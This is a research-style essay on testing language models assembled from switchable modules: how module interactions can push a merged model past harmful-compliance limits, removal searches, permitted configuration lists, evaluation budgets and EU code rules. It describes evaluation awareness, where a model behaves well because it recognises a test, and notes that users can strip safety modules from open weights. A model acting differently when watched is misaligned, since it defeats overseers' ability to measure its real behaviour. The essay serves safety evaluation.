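Testers have begun to use covering arrays on language models (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*), so it matters whether the interaction rule holds for these models. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that it holds for software because programmers rarely write code that runs only when many variables have particular values. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer.

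Programmers don't write the branches in a neural network, so the usual reason for expecting faults to need few conditions doesn't carry over to merged models. Each neuron sums many inputs, and every active module can contribute to that sum, so three modules can make a threshold neuron fire when no pair does. Evidence from merged models is therefore needed to tell how many conditions their faults require.

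Even if the modules' effects simply add, a merged model can exceed a safety limit that it stays within when only one module is on. If each effect is small, it may take many modules to exceed the limit. Suppose a merged model's log-odds of complying with a harmful request rather than refusing start at −5, and each of 20 modules adds 0.5. The model complies 1% of the time with one module on and 3% with three. If the safety limit is 25%, the model first exceeds it with eight modules on, when it complies 27% of the time.

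An evaluator who tested all 1,351 configurations with up to three modules, and recorded only pass or fail, would see no failures. An evaluator who recorded the logits could predict the fault from single-module tests. Random testing would find it almost at once, because 87% of configurations have at least eight modules on. A covering array would also find it if it included a test with every module on, as the array for four modules does. A few tests of large configurations are therefore worth running even when an evaluator is confident that modules interact only in pairs.

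### Learning from small combinations

Some tests on neural networks support predicting the effects of large combinations from those of small ones. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) changed the inputs to image and text classifiers, for example by blurring and brightening a picture at the same time. It measured accuracy under one or two changes and trained a statistical model to predict accuracy under three or four. The model's predictions were off by less than 7% on average. But modules change a model's weights, not its inputs, so they may not combine in the same way.

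Kim and Wang (2026), in *HyperFix*, worked with modules. They took CLIP models fine-tuned for eight image tasks and merged every subset of two or more by averaging the task vectors. They then trained a small neural network to correct the merged weights:

1. Describe each task by how much its task vector overlaps with each of the eight task vectors, and average these descriptions over the tasks in the subset.
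2. Feed the average to the small network, which outputs a rank-4 correction for every weight matrix in the merged model.
3. Train the small network on subsets up to a chosen size, so that the corrected merge gives the same predictions on each task as the model fine-tuned for that task.
4. Apply it to larger subsets with no further training.

HyperFix is the version trained on subsets of up to three tasks, but Kim and Wang also tested other limits. The scores below are the merged model's accuracy as a share of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The third column averages over merges of two to eight tasks.

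| Largest subset used in training | Number of training subsets | Average over all merge sizes | Merge of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| 1 | 8 | 82.0% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 36 | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 92 | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 162 | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 95.9% | 94.7% |

Training the small network on single tasks didn't help, probably because a single task vector already reproduces its fine-tuned model and leaves nothing to correct. Adding pairs raised the average by 8.4 points and adding trios by another 4.0, while all the larger subsets together added only 1.5. The network could therefore learn most of how to merge eight tasks from merges of two or three.

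This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the interactions. The network trained on trios had 92 subsets to learn from instead of 36 and made the same number of passes through them, so some of its gain may come from longer training. The average also includes merges of two and three tasks, which were in its training set. On the merge of all eight tasks, training on subsets of every size beat training on trios by 2.7 points. Averaging the task vectors also dilutes them, and this dilution causes part of the loss that the network repairs.

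Kim and Wang offer a theoretical reason to expect that testing small subsets is enough. If the weight changes are small and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, the error in a linear approximation of the loss's gradient shrinks with the square of the size of the changes. More generally, an interaction between two modules depends on the product of two small changes, and an interaction among three depends on the product of three. Halving every mixing weight would therefore cut two-module interactions to about a quarter and three-module interactions to about an eighth.

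Their proof that the correction carries over to larger subsets needs the stronger assumption that the ideal correction is close to a smooth function of the subset's average description. This assumes much of what an evaluator would want to find out. A threshold neuron also violates the smoothness condition.

The evidence from language models is less reassuring. Zhu's interaction ratio under the training template was tiny for pairs but rose steeply for four and six modules. Pairwise interactions alone could still explain this rise. Six modules contain fifteen pairs, and the distance used in the ratio grows roughly with the square of a small departure from additivity. If all fifteen interactions acted in the same direction, they could make that distance up to 225 times as large as for a single pair. Comparing the six-module merges with a forecast that includes every pairwise interaction would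 show whether interactions among three or more modules also matter.

### What an average can hide

Even a perfect record on average accuracy would not rule out a fault that occurs only when many modules are on together. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy by 50 points whenever ten particular modules are on. It affects one configuration in 1,024, so it lowers the average over all configurations by about 0.05 points.

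Kim and Wang's averages could hide a failure in the same way. There are 70 ways to merge four of their eight tasks. If one of those merges did 44 points worse than it should, their overall average would fall by less than 0.1 points. They also report how much the merges vary, which is more informative. With the correction, the four-task merge scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so none can be more than about 13 points below the average. But each score is itself an average over four tasks, so one task in one merge could still have lost about 50 points. Reporting the lowest single-task score at each merge size would show whether this happened.

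Averaging over prompts also hides faults. A model that goes wrong on one prompt in a thousand loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, even if that prompt is a request for help with a weapon. A safety fault may not lower accuracy at all, because a merged model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests can solve maths problems as well as before.

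## When tests of a few configurations can stand for the rest

An evaluator who tests 20 configurations out of a million needs an argument that the others are no more dangerous. Developers already write arguments of this kind about whole models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, makes its case about misaligned AI through a series of numbered claims. For a library of modules, the argument needs three premises:

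1. The tested configurations include the most dangerous one.
2. The tests would reveal a fault if there were one.
3. Customers receive the configurations that the evaluator tested.

### Testing only the model with every module on

The shortest test plan is to test one model with every module switched on. If adding a module never makes a model less dangerous, no other configuration can be more dangerous than that one. GRAM gives this assumption some support, because its virology performance was about the same with one module on as with all four. Roland and colleagues also gradually raised one module's output from zero to full strength, which restored its capability and left general performance unchanged.

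The assumption fails for some other modules. The same researchers' virology LoRA adapter worked better alone than with the other three also switched on, and the merge of four public adapters did better at school maths at half strength than at full strength. Testing only the full-strength model with every module on would underestimate what such modules can do.

Modules that reduce danger cause larger errors. Suppose a developer has modules for virology, laboratory planning, safety and legal writing. The safety module makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the legal module happens to interfere with the virology one. The evaluator measures how often the model gives useful answers to harmful requests about viruses, and sets a limit of 25%. With no modules on, the log-odds of a useful answer are −5. Virology adds 3, planning adds 2, safety subtracts 4, and legal writing subtracts 2 if virology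 is on.

| Modules on | Log-odds | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| All four | −6 | 0.2% |
| All except virology | −7 | 0.1% |
| All except planning | −8 | 0.03% |
| All except safety | −2 | 12% |
| All except legal writing | −4 | 2% |
| Virology and planning only | 0 | 50% |

With all four modules on, the model almost never helps. With only virology and planning on, it helps half the time, and this is the only one of the sixteen configurations above the limit. Testing the base model and each module alone would also miss the problem, since the highest rate among those five configurations is 12%.

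### Removing one module at a time

The four removal tests in the table also pass, but their rates show where to look. Removing safety or legal writing makes the model more dangerous, so both were protecting it. Switching both off gives the configuration that fails. For n modules, this search takes n + 2 tests:

1. Test the model with every module on.
2. Remove each module in turn, and test again.
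3. Switch off every module whose removal raised the danger, and test what remains.

The search takes 22 tests for twenty modules. It is certain to find the worst configuration if each module either always raises the danger or always lowers it, whatever else is on, and if removing a protective module from the full set always has a visible effect. The evaluator has to record rates or logits, because pass/fail results from the removal tests would be the same for every module.

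The search can miss modules whose protections overlap. If two modules each carry enough refusals to protect the model, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both leaves it unprotected. Removing every pair would catch this, but would take another 190 tests for 20 modules. Switching off all the safety-trained modules together is quicker, though it wouldn't find accidental protection like that of the legal module.

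A module might also be protective in one combination and harmful in another. For example, a general instruction module could add some refusals but also help the model use another module's knowledge. Testing a random sample of configurations is a useful check because the bound it gives doesn't depend on how modules interact.

### Permitting a short list

A developer can avoid arguing about untested configurations by not offering them. If the customers of a 20-module library fall into twelve roles, the developer can define one configuration for each role and test all twelve. A weaker rule, requiring only that the safety module stay on, still leaves 524,288 configurations.

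Current practice with safeguards is close to a permitted list. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. If Anthropic can relax each set of safeguards independently, there are four possible configurations, as there would be with two modules.

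A permitted list doesn't stop a customer from using two configurations in turn. In the earlier two-step task, someone with access to both single-module configurations could use the right one for each step and succeed 81% of the time, as if the developer had offered the pair. The evaluator therefore has to consider which configurations one person can use, as well as what each can do.

### Whether the tests would reveal a fault

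Testing the right configuration can still miss its faults if the test isn't suited to them. Because the training template can mask interactions between modules, each configuration needs tests in several prompt formats. It also needs tasks that use two of its modules at once.

Attempts to draw out hidden abilities also have to be repeated. Developers can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text of the code's rules for the most advanced models. These rules require developers to try to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and they list fine-tuning as one method.

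Roland and colleagues report fine-tuning GRAM only in configurations with at most one module on. Fine-tuning could matter more when several modules are on, because a skill that seems lost in a merge may need only a little training to return. Related modules might also make a missing module's knowledge easier to relearn.

A test also has to be large enough to catch rare faults. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company runs about 4,100 audit sessions on each model, in which another AI model probes it in simulated scenarios. If a fault appeared in one session in a thousand, 4,100 independent sessions would have a 98% chance of catching it. Anthropic compared different safeguards on a smaller set of about 720 scenarios, and running each of these once would have a 51% chance of catching the same fault. Both percentages assume that the scenarios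 resemble real use and that the judge recognises the fault. Anthropic acknowledges that most sessions are in English and that few are very long.

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activations that linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema mainly criticises the company for giving little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic had reported only modest effects for the earlier Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a module could change how readily a model recognises a test, so a reassuring measurement on one configuration may not apply to another.

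### An illustrative budget

The illustrative budget below uses the public price of Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written), the size of Anthropic's audit, and 20 working days of expert testing, which the EU code treats as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The other quantities are assumptions.

| Work on one configuration | Assumed amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
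| Behaviour audit | 4,100 sessions, each reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 | $9,840 |
| Questions in three prompt formats | 6,000 answers, each reading 1,000 tokens and writing 2,000 | $528 |
| Tasks that need two modules | 1,000 attempts, each reading 100,000 tokens and writing 20,000 | $1,600 |
| Fine-tuning attempts | Four runs at $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Expert testing | Two people for 20 days at $1,000 a day | $40,000 |

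The automated work comes to about $20,000 and the full set to about $60,000.

| Test plan | Configurations | Automated work only | With experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 modules, every configuration | 16 | $320,000 | $960,000 |
| 10 modules, every configuration | 1,024 | $20 million | $61 million |
| 20 modules, every configuration | 1,048,576 | $21 billion | $63 billion |
| 20 modules, removal search | 22 | $440,000 | $1.3 million |
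| 20 modules, permitted list | 12 | $240,000 | $720,000 |

A large developer can afford to test all sixteen configurations of a four-module model like GRAM, so it hardly needs the shortcuts there, though they are unavoidable with 20 modules. A developer could save more by running the automated tests on all twelve permitted configurations and sending only the most worrying one to the experts, which would cost about $280,000.

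The cost per configuration also grows with the number of active modules. The budget allows 1,000 attempts at two-module tasks in total. Twenty active modules form 190 pairs, and 1,000 attempts for each pair would cost $304,000, about five times as much as everything else in the budget. Evaluators would probably have to test only the pairs that could plausibly do harm together.

### Which versions developers test

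Developers already test different versions of a model for different purposes. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what ordinary users get. External testers received a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

For some biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden the model's abilities. In an earlier test of Claude Opus 5's ability to run online influence campaigns, Anthropic used the helpful-only version to measure how capable the model was and the fully trained version to see whether it would refuse.

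Removing refusals doesn't isolate ability perfectly. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Expert testers also found that it made overoptimistic plans, a fault that Anthropic thinks may be stronger in that version than in the released one. It was also an earlier training snapshot, though Anthropic judged it representative. According to the card's summary of the risk evaluations, they all used the final snapshot, which conflicts with this more detailed account.

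Even a version name can be ambiguous. The card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones, so a vetted customer may receive something slightly different from the model in the capability tests. An exact record of combined modules would include the weights, the merging method, the mixing weights and any router settings.

A hosted product may also contain more than one model. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked a request, the service could pass it to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't easily tell which model was answering, and its chart shows a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate the model.

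In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) describes two further effects in Fable 5.1. Its cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score by 5.1 points on a benchmark with no cybersecurity tasks, and every successful attack in the company's own tests ran on the fallback model. Testing the main model alone would have missed those attacks. An evaluator needs to test both the weights and the complete service, including any system that chooses which modules or models handle a request.

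### Relying on tests of a similar model

The EU code has a rule for letting one model's tests count towards another. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or immaterial differences.
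3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, although models already on the market when the code appeared can also qualify. The developer must also know the reference model well. A new model that meets the conditions doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

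The code doesn't mention switchable modules, but the rule suggests a test plan for them. A developer could fully assess the model with every module on, then run quick benchmarks on the other configurations. In the four-module example, removing the safety module would violate the third condition, because that module is a known safeguard. LoRA adapters that do better alone than together could violate the second, because a single-module configuration might outscore the model with every module on.

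Interference that nobody knows about is harder to catch. The quick benchmarks might show that virology and planning score higher without the legal module, but only if the developer runs them on that configuration. They also may not include a task that needs both virology and planning. The rule reduces the work for each configuration, but the developer still has to test each one.

For risk assessment, the code defines a "model" to include its most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. For comparisons such as the "similarly safe" rule, however, a model means a single version, so reassuring results for one configuration don't automatically extend to a whole family.

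If a developer deliberately changes a released model in a way that materially undermines its safety argument, the code also requires the developer to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Adding a module could easily have this effect, because it doubles the number of possible configurations.

Similarly, Anthropic may omit expensive studies when one of its own models doesn't advance the state of the art, on the grounds that the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is reasonable for a slightly weaker model of the same design, but less convincing for a new combination of modules, which could be weaker on average and still be the first to combine two dangerous skills.

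### Hosted models and open weights

The third premise is easiest to defend for a hosted model, because the operator's software controls which modules each customer can use. The operator can refuse any configuration not on its list, log what it serves, and withdraw a configuration if a fault appears. This protection holds only if the access controls work and nobody steals the weights.

A developer who publishes the weights loses that control. Anyone can switch modules on or off, change their mixing weights, subtract a safety module or add modules made by other people. A list of permitted configurations then becomes only advice, and evaluators can't test modules that other people haven't built yet.

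Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dual-use modules before releasing a model's weights. The all-modules-on shortcut would then apply only to the modules that remain. The evaluator should also test the release after removing its safety modules and after fine-tuning it, since users can do both.

A developer also has to delete the same modules from every release. Suppose a developer publishes one version of a GRAM model with only the cybersecurity module and another with only the virology module. Both versions have the same shared weights, so a user could copy the virology module into the first version. The evaluator would therefore have to test the two modules together before the second release, even though neither published file contains both.
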